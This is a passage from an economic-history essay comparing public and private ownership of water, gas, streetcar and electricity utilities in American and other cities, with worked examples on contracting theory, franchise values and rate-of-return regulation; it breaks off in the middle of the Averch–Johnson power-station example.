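Water supply is a good test of Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's argument about savings that a contract fails to rule out. Suppose a city's contract with a water company fixes the price and the pressure but cannot cover everything that affects the water's safety. The company finds a way to save c dollars a year, perhaps by moving its intake closer to town, but the change does b dollars' worth of harm to people's health. The company keeps c and does not bear b, so it makes the change even if b is much larger. A public manager would need the city's approval, and the city should agree only if c is larger than b.

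For improvements, private operation has the advantage. Say that a better filter would be worth v dollars to the residents and would take k dollars' worth of effort to develop. Because the contract does not require it, the company has to negotiate an extra payment, and the model assumes that the two sides split the gain equally. A public manager gets less, because the city could replace the manager and still keep part of the idea. Let λ, a number between 0 and 1, be the share of the gain that the city would lose if the manager left. Then

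- the private company develops the filter if v/2 > k;
- the public manager develops it only if λv/2 > k.

If v is $100,000, k is $30,000 and λ is one-half, the company would receive $50,000 and go ahead, while the manager would receive $25,000 and would not. If moving the intake saves $20,000 and does $100,000 of harm, only the company would move it. Public ownership is therefore better where harmful savings are a serious danger and new ideas matter less. The argument also assumes that nobody can enforce a rule against the harm. If an inspector could detect the polluted water and fine the company more than $20,000 a year, the company would leave the intake where it was, and the city would keep the benefit of private incentives.

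New Orleans looks like a good example. From 1878, a private company with an exclusive right to supply most of the city pumped in unfiltered water from the Mississippi, which carried sewage from thousands of towns upstream. It also refused to extend its pipes to outlying districts. After a court put the company into receivership, the city acquired the system in 1908 and installed filters. Troesken reports that the length of water mains per person grew 4.5-fold between 1905 and 1915, and that typhoid, which had been rising, began a permanent decline.

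But the water in New Orleans was visibly muddy, and almost nobody drank it, so its poor quality was not the kind of hidden defect that the theory is about. Private water companies were also more likely than public ones to have expensive filtration plants in the early twentieth century, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Some of them may have needed filters because their rivers were dirtier. The companies were also liable, at least on paper, for disease outbreaks that their water caused.

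The theory fits network extension better than water purity. Cutler and Miller point out that it is hard to specify in a contract which unbuilt neighborhoods will need pipes, or which new source a growing city should use. A written duty also helps only if somebody enforces it. The Manhattan Company's charter provided for its dissolution if it failed in its duty, but in 1808 the legislature gave it another ten years. New York's mayor, DeWitt Clinton, was then both a state senator and a director of the company's bank.

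### Clean water and mortality

If clean water saved many lives, the choice of who supplied it could matter a great deal. The most influential estimate of its effect comes from Cutler and Miller (2005), who studied death rates in 13 large American cities from 1900 to 1936. They compared the change in each city after it began to filter or chlorinate its water with the change in cities that had not yet done so. They attributed 43% of the fall in total mortality and 74% of the fall in infant mortality to clean water.

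Anderson, Charles and Rees (2019), in *Public Health Efforts and the Decline in Urban Mortality*, checked the original records and found that 79 of the 410 infant death counts were wrong. They also objected to the population figures behind the total death rates. Up to 1917, Cutler and Miller had used published rates based on the census bureau's estimates of city growth, and after that they had interpolated between censuses. Detroit grew much faster than the bureau expected, so its published death rate for 1917 was 1,894 per 100,000, when the better population figure gives 1,405. The change of method in 1918 therefore created a sudden false drop in Detroit's death rate, and a false rise in cities whose population the bureau had overestimated.

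| Estimated effect of filtration | Infant deaths | All deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original 2005 estimates, 13 cities | −35% | −15% |
| After correcting data errors | −12% | −12% |
| Also using consistent population figures | −12% | −8% |
| Anderson and colleagues' own estimates, 25 cities, 1900–1940 | −11% to −12% | −1% to −2% |

The last figure for all deaths is too small to distinguish from zero. Total mortality in the 13 cities fell by about 30% over the period, so a 12% effect would explain about two-fifths of the fall, while a 1% or 2% effect would explain almost none of it.

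Cutler and Miller (2020), in their *Comment* on this reanalysis, accepted the corrections to the infant data but still attributed 38% of the fall in total mortality to filtration. They showed that the estimates depended heavily on a seemingly minor choice about how to count the year a filtration plant opened. If a plant opened in October, they counted a full year of clean water, whereas Anderson and colleagues often counted a quarter of a year. With Anderson and colleagues' dates, counting part-years as full years raised the estimated effect on all deaths from about 9% to 14%. An estimate this sensitive to how a few opening years are counted is not a firm basis for the larger figure. The infant estimate for the 13 cities is even more sensitive. It is about 12% with Cutler and Miller's original dates, 5% (not distinguishable from zero) with Anderson and colleagues' dates, and 14% with the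 latter dates and part-years counted as full years. The evidence on typhoid is more consistent, since several studies have found that filtration sharply reduced it.

Averages can also hide who benefited. *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition* (NBER), by the three critics, reports no effect of chlorination on mortality in general. In a separate study with Tianyi Wang, they found that it reduced deaths among Black infants by 9% and had no visible effect on white infants. They suggest that Black families may have been less able to boil or disinfect their water.

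All of these studies measure the effect of treating water, and none compares public with private owners. *Water for Life* (Galiani, Gertler and Schargrodsky, 2004) makes that comparison in Argentina, where water companies in about 30% of municipalities were privatized in the 1990s. It compares child deaths in those municipalities with deaths in places that kept public water. In the version published in 2005, privatization reduced child mortality by about 8% overall and by 26% in the poorest areas. Deaths from infectious and parasitic diseases fell, while deaths from causes unrelated to water did not, which makes it less likely that the privatizing towns were simply growing richer or getting better hospitals.

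Troesken notes that before privatization, some Argentine public companies had such bloated payrolls that they could not afford to repair burst mains, leaving whole neighborhoods without water for weeks. The public takeover in New Orleans and the private takeovers in Argentina had similar results, apparently because the new operators invested in pipes and repairs that the old ones had neglected. Ownership mattered because it determined whether the operator could raise the money for this work and had a reason to spend it.

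Enforceable standards may matter as much as ownership, but these cases do not isolate their effect. The largest Argentine concession, in Buenos Aires, required the operator to extend the network, so private ownership and new obligations began at the same time. The government canceled the concession in 2006 after a long dispute over frozen prices. In the United States, many publicly owned systems had deteriorated so far by the late 1970s that they could not meet federal water quality guidelines. Cities could use the guidelines to identify failing systems, but they still had to pay for the repairs.

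### Why gas regulation kept changing

American gas companies stayed private, but the rules they worked under changed every few decades. From about 1850, companies needed a city franchise, which usually set a maximum price in dollars. Falling costs soon made the maximum irrelevant. Cleveland set one company's maximum at $3 per thousand cubic feet in 1867, and within a few years the company was charging $2. Competition lowered prices further, but only briefly. In Chicago, a price war in the late 1880s cut the price from $2.25 to $1, but the companies then merged and raised it by 25%.

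Troesken explains how this system led to bribery. Investors feared that a city would act against them once their pipes were in the ground, so they demanded near-monopoly prices to recover their money quickly. A franchise on those terms was very valuable, and some of its value went to the officials who granted it. In Grand Rapids, Michigan, courts convicted the mayor and several councillors of taking part in a scheme to sell a water franchise.

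From about 1900, many states let cities set gas prices without the company's consent. Politicians could now win votes by promising cheap gas, or take bribes to keep the price high. Chicago's new mayor had campaigned for 70-cent gas. When the city's expert concluded that any price below 77 cents would deny the companies a reasonable return, the city dismissed him and paid another expert five times as much to recommend 70. The companies fought the decision in court for nearly two decades and won. In San Francisco, voters elected supervisors who had promised 75-cent gas. In 1906, fifteen of the sixteen took bribes from the gas company to set the price at 85 cents.

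The companies then lobbied for state commissions, which they expected to be less hostile than city councils, and 29 states created one between 1910 and 1920. According to Troesken, the commissions at first kept prices well below monopoly level without ruining the companies, but the companies gradually captured them. A study of electric companies in 1962 found that regulation lowered prices by only 3%. The evidence that regulation became less effective is mixed, however, because the economists George Stigler and Claire Friedland found that it had little effect on electricity prices even in the commissions' early decades.

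The few cities that owned their gasworks had problems with patronage. The superintendent in Wheeling, West Virginia, hired about 20% more men than he needed, partly because they worked in elections, and employees had to contribute between $2 and $75 each to campaigns. Across the country, in cities where patronage was common, state and local employees earned 40% more per hour than comparable private workers. Spending on payrolls and unprofitably low prices left less money for maintenance. Pipes last through several mayors' terms, so the damage from neglect appeared slowly.

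Troesken concludes from this history that corruption grows under any system until voters will no longer tolerate it. A change of system breaks up the existing arrangements between companies, officials and workers, and service improves until new ones form. On this view, it matters little whether the change is from private to public or the reverse, which would explain why New Orleans and Argentina both gained.

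Selection could produce the same pattern, because governments usually change a system when its service is at its worst, and almost any competent successor will then look like an improvement. Technology and political fashion also changed, although Troesken doubts that technology was decisive, because gas, airlines, trucking and banking were all deregulated at about the same time. The main difficulty for his theory is that some systems last. New York has not returned to private water since 1842, and most American cities still own their waterworks.

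## Streetcars

Cities took over waterworks because they needed more water than private companies would supply. Private companies, by contrast, built streetcar lines eagerly and made money from them for decades. According to Glaeser, the number of American cities that owned street railways rose from two in 1912 to sixteen in 1922. During that decade, inflation and the automobile sent the once-profitable streetcar monopolies into decline.

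### What a franchise was worth

A streetcar company needed a franchise to lay rails in the streets and run cars on them. *The Street Railway Question in Chicago* (Fairlie, 1907) reports that the city's first effective franchise, granted in 1858, allowed horse-drawn cars for 25 years, capped the fare at five cents and made the owners pay a third of paving costs.

Streetcars took space from everyone else who used the street, because the rails obstructed wheels and sleighs and the cars had the right of way. Cities could have charged for this space, but Glaeser found that most charged little or nothing, sometimes for terms as long as 999 years. A company could then share the value of the free space with the officials who voted for the franchise. Companies that had to bargain for space built in different places. In Chicago, an elevated railway needed the consent of most property owners along its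 route, so companies generally built over alleys. New York's elevated railways paid nothing and ran above the avenues.

In 1898 the promoter Robert Snyder sought Central Traction, a fifty-year streetcar franchise in St. Louis that covered more than 100 miles of streets and paralleled nearly every line in the city. The franchise was meant to force a merger, because its holder could threaten each of the six main companies with ruinous competition. Snyder paid $250,000 in bribes, according to Wetmore (1904), who was then city editor of the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* and had a dozen reporters investigating. The city's assembly passed the franchise over the mayor's veto, and Snyder sold it for $1,250,000. The companies merged in 1899.

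Glaeser writes that Snyder formally paid nothing for the franchise, but the franchise required yearly payments to the city. *Newspapers and New Politics* (Nord, 1979) reports that these started at $10,000 and reached $30,000, for a total of $1 million. If they rose evenly, together they were worth about $300,000 in 1898 at 5% interest. The buyer took on these payments on top of the purchase price, so the use of the streets was worth about $1.55 million. The city received about a fifth of this, the bribed officials received about a sixth, and Snyder kept most of the rest.

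An auction could have given the city most of Snyder's share. Missouri's Julian law required cities to sell franchises to the highest bidder, but the assembly ignored the law, which was struck down in November 1898. But even an honest auction would have left riders paying monopoly fares, because companies would have bid more for the right to charge them.

Chicago had a similar fight in the same year. Charles Yerkes, a financier who controlled the lines on the north and west sides, wanted longer franchises because most of the existing ones expired in 1903. By 1897 his companies had $58.7 million in stocks and bonds outstanding, about twice the $29.75 million cost of their tracks, cars and other plant recorded in their own books. A new state law allowed city councils to grant fifty-year franchises, and on December 5, 1898, an alderman introduced an ordinance to extend the companies' franchises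 by fifty years. It set a five-cent fare for the first twenty years and gave the city between 0.5% and 3% of the companies' receipts.

Reformers in the Municipal Voters' League had prepared for this by publishing each alderman's record on franchise votes. All the leading newspapers opposed the extension except the one Yerkes had bought. Some citizens wore tiny nooses in their buttonholes. On December 19, the council voted 32 to 31 to refer all streetcar matters to a committee that had no duties and never met. Yerkes sold his holdings the next year.

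Nord attributes the different outcomes in Chicago and St. Louis largely to newspapers and political organization. The leading St. Louis papers opposed Central Traction too, but they had treated earlier streetcar disputes as party contests, and the main reform group had fallen apart in 1897. Publicity could therefore defeat a corrupt franchise without public ownership, though in Chicago it did so by one vote, and the majority included former bribe-takers whom the mayor had won over.

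### Glasgow waits for a lease to end

Glasgow built and owned its tramlines, which it leased in the early 1870s to a private company that ran horse-drawn cars. According to an 1892 article in The Nineteenth Century, the company paid the city £490,000 over 21 years, £150,000 more than the lines had cost, and still paid its shareholders an average dividend of 8%. So the city knew before the lease ended that the business was profitable.

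The company refused to hand over its cars, horses and depots. Brash's *Tramways* recounts that the city had six months to build 240 cars and nine depots and buy 3,000 horses. It also had to train a full staff, because the company had kept most of its employees to run competing horse buses. City service began on July 1, 1894, and the company's buses soon stopped running.

Ridership rose from 54 million trips in the company's last year to about 99 million in the city's third. On the original 54 million trips, the lower fares saved passengers about £98,000 a year. A London newspaper report, reprinted in 1897 as *Municipal Enterprise*, put the saving at £180,000, but that is too high because it includes extra trips, many of which would not have happened at the old fares. The city also made a gross profit of about £84,600, so it was not simply using taxes to pay for cheap fares.

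Glasgow then electrified its horse trams between 1898 and 1902. The trams carried 311 million passengers in 1914, and the city paid off the tramway debt in 1917. Good management helped, but so did timing, because the city took over just before electrification and long before most people could buy cars. From 1930, the law also protected the city's service by barring other operators from carrying bus passengers on trips entirely within Glasgow, as Brash notes. The cheap fares ended after 1945, when maintenance costs rose and people moved to new housing that the trams did not reach.

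### Chicago settles for regulation

Chicago could not wait for its streetcar franchises to expire, because nobody knew when they would. The companies claimed that a confusing 1865 state law had extended them to 99 years, and the city denied it. Service was so bad that voters repeatedly supported municipal ownership, though by shrinking majorities.

| Vote | Question | Yes | No | Share voting yes |
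|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1902 | Municipal ownership | 142,826 | 27,998 | 84% |
| 1904 | Acquire the lines without delay | 121,957 | 50,807 | 71% |
| 1905 | Grant a franchise to any company | 59,013 | 152,135 | 28% |
| 1906 | Issue $75 million in certificates to buy or build lines | 110,225 | 106,859 | 51% |
| 1906 | Municipal operation | 121,916 | 110,323 | 52% |
| 1907 | Accept regulated private operation | 165,846 | 132,720 | 56% |

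Edward Dunne won Chicago's 1905 mayoral election by promising immediate municipal ownership of the streetcars. According to Morton's *Public Transportation and the Failure of Municipal Socialism in Chicago, 1905-1907*, he took office without a clear plan. Dunne invited Glasgow's tramway manager, James Dalrymple, to advise him. Dalrymple recommended a deal with the companies, citing the disputed franchises and the way American cities did their work. Dunne kept Dalrymple's report from the public for months.

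In 1906 the US Supreme Court rejected the companies' claim to 99-year franchises. That spring, voters narrowly approved the certificates, but municipal operation fell short of the 60% it needed. Both sides now had reason to bargain. The companies valued their property and remaining rights at $73.6 million, while a commission of engineers valued them at $51 million. Most of the gap was over the franchises, which the companies valued at $24.2 million and the engineers at $9 million. The two sides settled on $50 million. The companies' stocks and bonds had a face value of $117 million in 1901, and the ruling showed how much of that depended on rights the companies did not have.

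Under the agreement, private companies would keep running the lines and spend about $40 million on improvements under the supervision of three engineers, two of them chosen by the city. After paying running costs and taxes, the companies would keep a 5% return on their investment. The city would get 55% of any remaining profit, and the companies would keep the rest.

The city could end the arrangement on six months' notice by buying the lines for $50 million plus the cost of improvements. But on April 18, 1907, sixteen days after voters approved the deal, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that the certificates counted toward the city's debt limit. Chicago therefore had a right to buy the lines but no practical way to pay for them. It could still transfer them to another private company, but generally at a 20% premium.

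Dunne opposed the final settlement and lost reelection the day it went to voters. Fairlie cautions against reading the vote as a collapse in support for public ownership, since nearly as many people voted against the settlement as had voted for municipal ownership in 1902. Morton argues that most voters had always cared more about cheap, efficient transportation than about who owned it, and the settlement promised improvements soon.

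### A competing line in San Francisco

San Francisco started its own streetcar line and left the main private company in business. The private franchise on Geary Street had expired, so the city rebuilt that line and opened it as the Municipal Railway in December 1912. Riders could compare this public option with the larger United Railroads, which was already notorious for its part in the city's bribery scandals.

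This route let San Francisco begin with one busy street, buy new equipment and avoid paying for a private company's old track or future profits. The city could also learn to run streetcars before taking on a whole network. The disadvantage was duplication, most visibly on Market Street, where city and company cars ran on parallel tracks. The city did not buy its private competitor until 1944, more than thirty years after the first municipal car ran.

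### How the nickel fare became a trap

For decades, streetcar owners did well with a five-cent fare. Chicago had set that maximum when horses pulled the cars, and electricity later made each trip cheaper to provide. Reformers in some cities were demanding three-cent fares, so a guaranteed five-cent fare protected the companies. Yerkes's proposed extension would have fixed the fare until about 1918.

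American consumer prices roughly doubled between 1914 and 1920, and wages rose too, so a fare fixed at five cents would have been ruinous for a streetcar company. Suppose a company carries 20 million riders a year at five cents and takes in $1 million. It spends $700,000 on running the cars and $200,000 on interest, which leaves $100,000 for its shareholders. If running costs rise by half, to $1.05 million, it can no longer cover them, let alone pay interest. A seven-cent fare would bring in $1.26 million even if a tenth of the riders left, enough to cover both running costs and interest. But voters had come to see a nickel as the normal price of a ride, and officials who allowed an increase risked losing their jobs.

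At the same time, streetcars faced new competition. From 1914, car owners began driving along streetcar routes and picking up passengers for a nickel, or "jitney" in the slang of the day. They could choose the short, busy trips. Streetcar companies charged the same fare for any distance, so they needed the profit from short trips to support their longer lines. Many cities soon restricted jitneys, but they could not stop people from buying their own cars. Private cars took riders away and slowed the streetcars by crowding the streets.

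By 1919, dozens of street railway companies were bankrupt and in receivership. Many owners had also let their tracks deteriorate while they waited for new franchises or a takeover. Selling to the city could now free them from a business with rising costs, fixed fares and large overdue repairs.

### Seattle pays $15 million

Seattle's main streetcar system belonged to a company controlled by Stone & Webster of Boston. Its owners stopped investing in worn track and equipment after 1907, according to University of Washington Libraries' *Seattle Municipal Street Railway Photograph Collection, 1913-1940*. In 1918, about 40,000 shipyard workers commuted, most of them by streetcar. The streetcar crews wanted a large raise and threatened to leave for the shipyards. To pay them, the company needed a fare of six or seven cents, but state law limited private lines to a nickel. The limit did not apply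 to public lines, according to Post Alley's *Seattle was a Streetcar City. Then it Wasn’t. Here’s What Happened* (2023), so a public buyer could raise the fare.

Federal officials warned that Seattle's shipyards would get no more contracts if workers could not reach the yards. Mayor Ole Hanson agreed to pay $15 million for about 200 miles of line, using 20-year bonds at 5% interest. He promised voters that fares alone would pay for the purchase. Archives West records that Oliver Erickson, a councilman who had long supported public ownership, thought the system was worth closer to $5 million. Erickson also warned that if motor vehicles kept taking passengers, the city might find itself "driving a white elephant". Voters approved the purchase by three to one, and the city took over on March 31, 1919. A later mayor investigated allegations that councilmen had taken bribes to support the deal,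 but nobody proved them.

Interest alone came to $750,000 in the first full year, equal to the fares from 15 million rides at a nickel each. By December 1920 the system had a nine-month deficit of more than $500,000. The city had raised the fare that year to three rides for a quarter, an increase of two-thirds. Revenue peaked in 1921 and never recovered. In 1922, after fourteen taxpayers sued, the state supreme court barred the city from using its general fund to support the streetcars. The bondholders had first claim on the fares, so the city had to postpone repairs.

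The city owed $833,000 a year on the bonds. This was evidently principal alone, with interest extra, because eight payments of that size match the reduction in the debt from $15 million to $8.3 million by 1929. If so, the total annual payment fell 18%, from about $1.58 million in the first year of repayment to $1.29 million in the eighth. Ridership fell by a third during the 1920s, so each remaining ride had to cover about a fifth more of the debt payment than before.

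The streetcar manager asked for a property tax in 1929, but established opinion was against taxing people to support transit. In 1932 the council brought in Walter Brown, who ran the city's last private line. Brown saved money by removing stops, but he could not cut wages, and riders hated the changes. Voters removed the mayor at the next election, and Brown left.

By 1936 the system had a $4 million deficit and still owed half of the principal. According to HistoryLink's *Street Railways in Seattle*, it took in about $11,000 a day, or roughly $4 million a year. The scheduled interest and principal payments would have taken about 30% of that. Voters rejected a refinancing plan in 1937. According to Wilma (2000), the mayor had to seize coins from the fares to pay workers, and the city defaulted on its debt. The company eventually accepted $3.25 million for what it was still owed, and a federal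 loan of about $10 million covered that payment and new buses. The last streetcar ran on April 13, 1941.

Even after this loss, Stone & Webster's company had recovered about $10 million of the purchase price, plus years of interest. That was about twice what Erickson had estimated the lines were worth.

### New York buys its private subways

New York had more control over its two private subway companies than Seattle had over its streetcars, because it owned much of their tunnel network. Its contracts with them also fixed the fare at five cents. When costs rose during and after the First World War, city politicians defended the five-cent fare, and Mayor John Hylan began a separate city-owned subway to compete with the companies. Glaeser attributes the companies' later financial trouble to fare restrictions, union wages and competition from the city's subway. The city bought both companies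 in 1940.

Before New York City bought the companies, it had been their landlord and competitor and had held down their fares. The British Post Office had been in a similar position with the telephone company. Such a buyer can lower the purchase price by keeping a business unprofitable, but it then inherits the consequences, including equipment that the private owners could not afford to replace. New York also inherited the nickel fare and kept it until 1948, though consumer prices had more than doubled since the first subway opened in 1904. The political reason for keeping the fare low remained after the city took over from the private owners who had lost money on it.

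### Did public ownership ruin transit?

Seattle best supports the view that it did. The city overpaid, politicians interfered with the managers, and tracks and cars wore out. In its first annual report, the street railway complained of too much interference from the council. Elections also made it hard to cut costs or close stops, even when the system was nearly bankrupt.

But the private line that Walter Brown ran was also failing. It had defaulted on its bonds before the council hired him, and it closed on January 1, 1937, four years before the last city streetcar stopped running. In a 1929 study of the city system, the economist Harry Purdy rejected the popular claim that municipal ownership had caused its financial trouble. Private owners had neglected the track before the city took over, and by 1930 the streetcars were competing with 90,000 private automobiles.

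The price itself hurt the streetcar system. If Seattle had paid $5 million on the same terms, its yearly payments would have been a third as large, saving about $1 million in the first year of repayment that the city could have spent on maintenance. The system would still have lost riders to cars, and by the 1930s it needed almost entirely new track to run modern streetcars. A fair price might have improved service and delayed the crisis, but it probably would not have saved the streetcars.

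Private operation did not protect Chicago's streetcars either. The Encyclopedia of Chicago's *Traction Ordinances* argues that the 1907 settlement limited the city's options so severely that it undermined the finances of mass transit and helped the automobile. Chicago's mayor was still asking for public ownership in 1919, and his *Thompson plan for people’s ownership and operation of street railway systems* (Thompson, 1919) promised a five-cent fare.

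Stradling's *Municipal Ownership* attributes some closures to strict fare limits but many others to General Motors and Firestone, which bought streetcar lines and replaced them with buses. Historians dispute how much difference these purchases made. The purchases cannot explain the closure in Seattle, where the city itself scrapped the streetcars after years of losses.

As with waterworks, the timing of a takeover can distort comparisons of service before and after it. Seattle bought its streetcars when demand was about to fall, so even a competent operator would probably have looked like a failure. Glasgow's trams had two decades of growth ahead of them, so their success is weaker evidence for public management than it first appears.

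Once fares could no longer cover the cost of good service, streetcar systems needed other funding or had to cut service. Seattle's public system faced the political pressures that come with public ownership but could not use general taxes, its main financial advantage. In later decades, governments became more willing to subsidize transit, and public transit authorities increasingly replaced struggling private bus companies, especially in the 1970s.

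## Electricity

Demand for electricity grew and its costs fell for decades, whereas Seattle bought its streetcars just as passengers began to leave. American households paid nearly 17 cents per kilowatt-hour at the start of the twentieth century and 5.6 cents in 1932. Power stations burned less than a quarter as much fuel per kilowatt-hour in 1932 as in 1902. Almost any owner could lower prices under these conditions, so falling prices alone are weak evidence for public ownership or for regulation.

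North American governments responded to private electricity companies in three ways. Cities built their own power stations, states set up commissions to control private companies' prices, and governments built regional public systems in Ontario and the Tennessee Valley.

### City power stations

Thomas Edison's company opened its Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882, initially serving 59 customers. Its direct current could not travel economically for more than a few blocks, so large cities needed many small stations and often had several rival companies. Glaeser notes that the utility expert Delos Wilcox still considered electricity "inherently the least monopolistic" of the utilities in 1912.

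Cities usually built power stations to light their own streets. Detroit opened one in 1895, after Mayor Hazen Pingree had argued that private companies charged too much and a corruption scandal had won him public support. Other towns built their own because they were too small to attract private investors. *History of municipal ownership in the electric-power industry in the United States*, a dissertation, lists this among the main causes of early municipal ownership, along with the lack of effective regulation and resentment of corrupt companies. Many towns could also add a generator to a waterworks they already owned.

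According to Glaeser, cities owned 22.5% of the country's power stations in 1902 and 50.7% in 1927. The public share of the country's power was much smaller in both years.

| | 1902 | 1907 |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal stations | 815 | 1,252 |
| Municipal share of stations | 22.5% | 26.6% |
| Municipal share of output | 7.8% | 4.9% |
| Average output of a municipal station (kilowatt-hours) | 240,000 | 231,000 |
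| Average output of a private station (kilowatt-hours) | 824,000 | 1,610,000 |

The average private station nearly doubled its output in five years, while the average municipal station's output fell slightly. The counting method widened the gap, because a company that kept one set of accounts for several power plants counted as one station. Suppose a region has ten private stations and five municipal ones, so cities own a third. If the private companies merge into two, the cities' share of the count rises to five out of seven, or 71%, without any new municipal stations.

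Alternating current made long-distance transmission practical, and in 1896 a plant at Niagara Falls began to supply Buffalo, more than 20 miles away. Private companies could now serve dozens of towns from one large station, while a municipal plant usually served only its own town. Between 1924 and 1932, more than a third of municipal utilities, over a thousand, disappeared. By 1932 cities produced about 5% of the country's power.

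A large company could also get by with less equipment if its customers used power at different times. If a town needs 1,000 kilowatts for lights in the evening and a factory needs 1,000 kilowatts during the day, separate plants need 2,000 kilowatts of equipment, half of it idle at any time. One company serving both needs only 1,000. Samuel Insull, who had been Edison's secretary and now ran the Chicago Edison Company, built his business on combining such customers.

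### Why Insull asked for regulation

In June 1898, six months before Chicago's council fought over Yerkes's streetcar franchises, Insull told the electric companies' trade association that public bodies should set electricity prices. In exchange, he wanted each company to have an exclusive franchise for its territory. *The Insull Speech of 1898* (Bradley, 2010) reprints much of the speech.

Insull's argument started from the cost of borrowing, which he considered by far the largest part of the cost of electricity. Competition frightened investors, so companies had to pay them more. The rivals eventually merged, and customers then paid for two sets of equipment. In round numbers, two $10 million systems financed at 8% cost $1.6 million a year in interest, while one system protected from competition and financed at 5% costs $500,000. Insull therefore expected the safest monopoly to have the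 lowest prices, provided that a public body limited them to cost plus a reasonable profit.

He also argued that a city should control the electricity business without running it. If the same politicians do both, voters cannot get rid of bad managers without throwing out the party in power.

Insull stood to gain from the plan because an exclusive franchise would protect his company from new rivals, and a public that trusted the regulator would have less reason to want a municipal plant. Bradley writes that Insull preferred state regulation to both local politics and municipalization. Other companies preferred to attack municipal plants directly. In *Municipalities vs. Private Corporations* (1900), Francisco, who had twelve years' experience in electric lighting, listed municipal plants that towns had sold or abandoned.

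Most utility executives opposed Insull at first. McDonald (1958), in *Samuel Insull and the Movement for State Utility Regulatory Commissions*, recounts that Insull shocked his contemporaries by insisting that a natural monopoly needed public control. But according to Bradley, the Boston Gas Company had already written most of the draft of the 1885 law that created its own regulator, a Massachusetts gas commission.

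Wisconsin's utilities came to support state regulation for similar reasons. During the depression of the 1890s, Milwaukee's streetcar and lighting company raised fares, had its taxes reduced and fought a bitter strike. Its head, Henry Clay Payne, was also a powerful figure in the state Republican party. Ranney's *Taming the jungle of public utilities* explains that Payne and other executives eventually backed state regulation because the cities might treat them worse.

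### The Wisconsin and New York commissions

Both states passed their utility laws in the summer of 1907. The economist John Commons drafted Wisconsin's, which extended the powers of the state railroad commission to heat, light, water, power and telephones. The law, printed in full in the Wisconsin Legislature's *Laws of Wisconsin, 1907* (1907), required every utility to provide adequate service at "reasonable and just" prices. The commission would value each utility's property, prescribe its accounts and decide how much the utility should set aside for depreciation. Utilities could keep only the books that the commission had approved.

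The law applied to municipal plants as well as private ones, and the commission had to publish each utility's costs and profits per unit of service. Anyone could therefore compare a city's costs with those of a private company in the next town. The law also made it a crime for a utility to give politicians free service, punishable by up to five years in prison.

In return, companies received protection from competition. Nobody could open a second electricity, gas or water system in a town until the commission had found, after a public hearing, that the public needed one. This rule also applied to the town itself, but the town could buy the existing company at any time, at a price the commission set.

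The right to buy was part of a new kind of franchise, the indeterminate permit, which lasted until the town bought the company or the permit otherwise ended under the law. Unlike the British telephone company's licence, it had no fixed end date to discourage investment. A Wisconsin company could build a power station in any year and expect to be paid for it if the town took over. Because the price covered property that was "actually used and useful" to the public, the company also had a reason to keep its equipment in service. However, a town could no longer pressure a company by starting to build a rival system, which was a disadvantage for public ownership.

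The legislature invited companies to exchange their existing franchises for the new permits because it doubted that it could force them to. According to Ranney, almost all of them accepted, giving up the chance of large profits in return for security. Wisconsin's supreme court upheld the law in 1911. In 1923, the US Supreme Court confirmed the legislature's doubts, ruling in *Superior Water, Light & Power Co. v. City of Superior* that the state could not replace a water company's contract with an indeterminate permit.

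Governor Charles Evans Hughes of New York persuaded the legislature to create two commissions, one for New York City and one for the rest of the state. According to the New York State Archives' *Public Service, Department of*, they could investigate complaints, order better service, set rates and supervise the sale of stocks and bonds. Control over securities mattered because companies often issued far more stock than their property was worth and then cited the dividends they owed as a reason for higher prices. The Wisconsin Legislative Reference Department's *Regulation of Public Utilities* (1907) compared New York's bill with Wisconsin's and dismissed New York's as "arbitrary power", though a Wisconsin agency was hardly neutral on the question.

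Business owners in New York had fewer objections. *The Public Service Commissions Law of New York State* describes a hearing in Rochester at which a chamber of commerce speaker said local businessmen welcomed the new commission as a barrier against "dangerous socialistic ideas" such as government ownership of railroads.

### How a commission sets prices

A commission first works out how much money a company should collect in a year:

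allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate of return × rate base)

The rate base is the value of the capital on which a regulated firm may earn a return. It is usually the original cost of the firm's plant and equipment, minus the depreciation customers have already paid for.

Suppose an electric company has spent $150 million on equipment and has recovered $50 million of it through depreciation. The remaining $100 million is its rate base. Half of this money came from bondholders at 6% interest and half from shareholders, whom the commission allows a 10% return, so the overall return is 8%, or $8 million. If operating costs are $30 million, depreciation is $5 million and taxes are $4 million, the company may collect $47 million. If it expects to sell 500 million kilowatt-hours, the average price is 9.4 cents per kilowatt-hour.

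The company is not guaranteed $8 million. If it sells less than expected, it earns less until the commission sets new prices. If it cuts its operating costs by $2 million, it keeps the savings until then, after which they go to customers. Longer gaps between price reviews therefore encourage efficiency, but customers wait longer to benefit.

Companies and commissions fought for decades over the rate base, the value of the property on which a company could earn a return. In 1898 the Supreme Court ruled that a regulated company had a right to a fair return on the "fair value" of its property, but did not settle how to measure this value. Commissions could not rely on a company's market value, because it depended on the prices they allowed. Cost could mean either the original cost or the cost of replacement. After the inflation of the First World War, a system built for $100 million might have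 cost $200 million to replace, and at an 8% return the choice between these figures was worth $8 million a year. In 1944 the court let commissions use either measure as long as the resulting prices were reasonable.

### The incentive to build too much

Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, showed that this formula can reward waste. Their model leaves out depreciation and taxes. A company uses an amount of capital K, which costs c per dollar per year, and an amount of labor L at a wage w. It receives revenue R, so its profit is

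profit = R − wL − cK.

The commission lets the company keep at most s per dollar of capital after it has paid for labor:

R − wL ≤ sK.

If s is higher than c and the company is earning as much as the commission allows, then R − wL equals sK, and

profit = (s − c)K.

The company can now increase its profit only by using more capital. It stops adding capital when customers will no longer pay enough to provide a return of s on all of it.

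Calculus shows how this distorts the company's choices. A company that maximizes profit under this limit hires labor until the last unit adds w to revenue, as any other company would. But it buys capital until the last dollar adds only

c − (s − c) × λ/(1 − λ),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how tightly the limit binds. This is less than c, so the company buys capital that brings in less than it costs. In effect, it treats capital as cheaper than it is.

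In the example of the electric company, suppose that investors would have been satisfied with 7%, although the commission allows 8%. The company needs a new power station. It could build a simple one for $50 million that burns $6 million of fuel a year, or an elaborate one for $80 million that burns $5 million. Ignoring depreciation, the yearly costs are:

| | Simple station | Elaborate station |
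|---|---|---|
| True cost (fuel plus 7% of capital) | $9.5 million | $10.6 million |
| What customers pay (fuel plus 8% of capital) | $10 million | $11.4 million |
| Extra profit for shareholders | $0.5 million | $0.8 million |

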